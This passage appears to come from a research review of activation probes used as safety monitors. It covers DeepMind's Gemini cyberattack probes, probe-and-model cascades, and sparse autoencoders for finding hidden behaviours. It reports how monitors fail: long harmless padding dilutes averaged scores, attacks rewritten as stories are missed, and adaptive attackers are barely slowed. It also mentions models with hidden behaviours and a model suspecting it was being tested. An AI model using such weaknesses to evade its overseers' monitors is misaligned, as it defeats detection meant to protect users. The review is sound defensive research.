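A deployed monitor has to handle whatever people send. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The results informed probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini.

The biggest problem was long prompts. The researchers trained almost all their probes on short ones, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. A standard linear probe averages its score over all the tokens. If a harmful 50-token request scores 10 on each token and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone. Taking the highest score avoids this, but the risk of a false alarm then grows with the number of tokens, just as it grows with the number of probes.

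The researchers chose a compromise for further tests. Their probe passes each activation through a small network, computes weighted averages over every run of ten tokens, and takes the highest. The table shows how some of the detectors did, with thresholds set to make false alarms on ordinary prompts especially rare:

| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
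|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| One probe that takes the highest token scores | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.5% |
| Chosen probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The linear probes in the first two rows differ only in how they combine scores across tokens. So a detector that misses almost everything may still use a good direction, and its failure would be weak evidence against the linear account.

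The last column covers attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as part of a story. The chosen probe missed twice as many of these as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

They also combined the two methods in a cascade, which uses the probe's score when it is clearly high or low and passes other prompts to Flash. With about 8 per cent of prompts passed on, the cascade had a lower error than either method alone, although the error bars were wide. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had tested a similar arrangement at Anthropic in 2025, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Their linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper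 Highlights of January 2026* reports that both companies now use cascades that start with a probe.

A cascade makes the false alarms from many matched probes easier to handle. At a threshold of 3, the 16 probes in the worked example would raise about 21,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations, compared with 1,350 for one probe. People couldn't review that many every day, but the language model in a cascade could.

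This works for cyberattacks because the evidence is in the prompt. If a model's text doesn't reveal what the model is concealing, a second stage that reads only the text may dismiss correct alarms along with false ones. The second stage then also has to examine activations, for example with more specialised probes or written descriptions.

Thresholds need retesting whenever a developer changes the model. The harmfulness probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. They flagged 38 to 68 per cent after the researchers moved them to distilled models, which had been trained further on a stronger model's outputs.

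That study also checked for shortcuts by training a classifier on only the words of the examples used for the probes. On the familiar collection, the word classifier's AUROC was at most 0.728, while the probes scored 0.878 to 0.931. On prompts by other authors, the word classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840. Part of the probes' apparent ability to read the model's internal state was therefore specific to the familiar collection, and for one model the probe did only slightly better than the word classifier on the new prompts.

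### Finding concepts that nobody has listed

Every probe-based monitor starts with a concept that someone has chosen. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that most of the disappointing results for SAEs come from tasks where the concept is chosen in advance, and that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody has specified.

They compare tasks in which a concept is the input with tasks in which it is the output. Answering "Does this text mention a basketball player?" means checking for a given concept, while answering "What makes people click on some headlines more than others?" means finding one. A probe can't answer the second question until someone suggests a concept to train it on, but a researcher can search a dictionary's thousands of candidates for the ones that predict clicks. Someone monitoring a model could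 similarly look for features that are unusually active in conversations that ended badly.

Part of the proposed explanation for SAEs' poor detection results is that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This can't be the whole explanation, because discarding irrelevant information can improve a classifier when training examples are scarce. The stronger part of the argument is that people already have good tools for known concepts but few that can list unknown ones.

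Smith and colleagues' experience fits this view. Their feature-based probes were poor detectors, but the researchers used them to quickly discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets. They removed these differences before comparing the detectors. Without the dictionary, the linear probe might have learned the formatting differences and seemed more accurate than it was.

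Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without SAEs could also identify misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets. Neurons and written descriptions can suggest concepts that nobody was looking for, too. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been given further training, and written descriptions revealed Claude Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested. No one has yet compared SAEs, neurons and written descriptions on enough models with known hidden behaviours to show which finds the most.

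The accounts also imply that a search through a feature dictionary could find pieces of a curve without showing that they belong together. It may also find no entry for deception if deception is a relation between features or, as in Lewis Smith's example of a used-car seller, a set of habits.

Once a search finds something, researchers have an ordinary detection task, in which they collect examples, train a probe and test it on new kinds of case. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. To estimate how often the search misses something, researchers would have to train models with many different hidden behaviours and count how many it finds. Even then, they would not know whether behaviours that arise by accident are as easy to find as deliberately trained ones.
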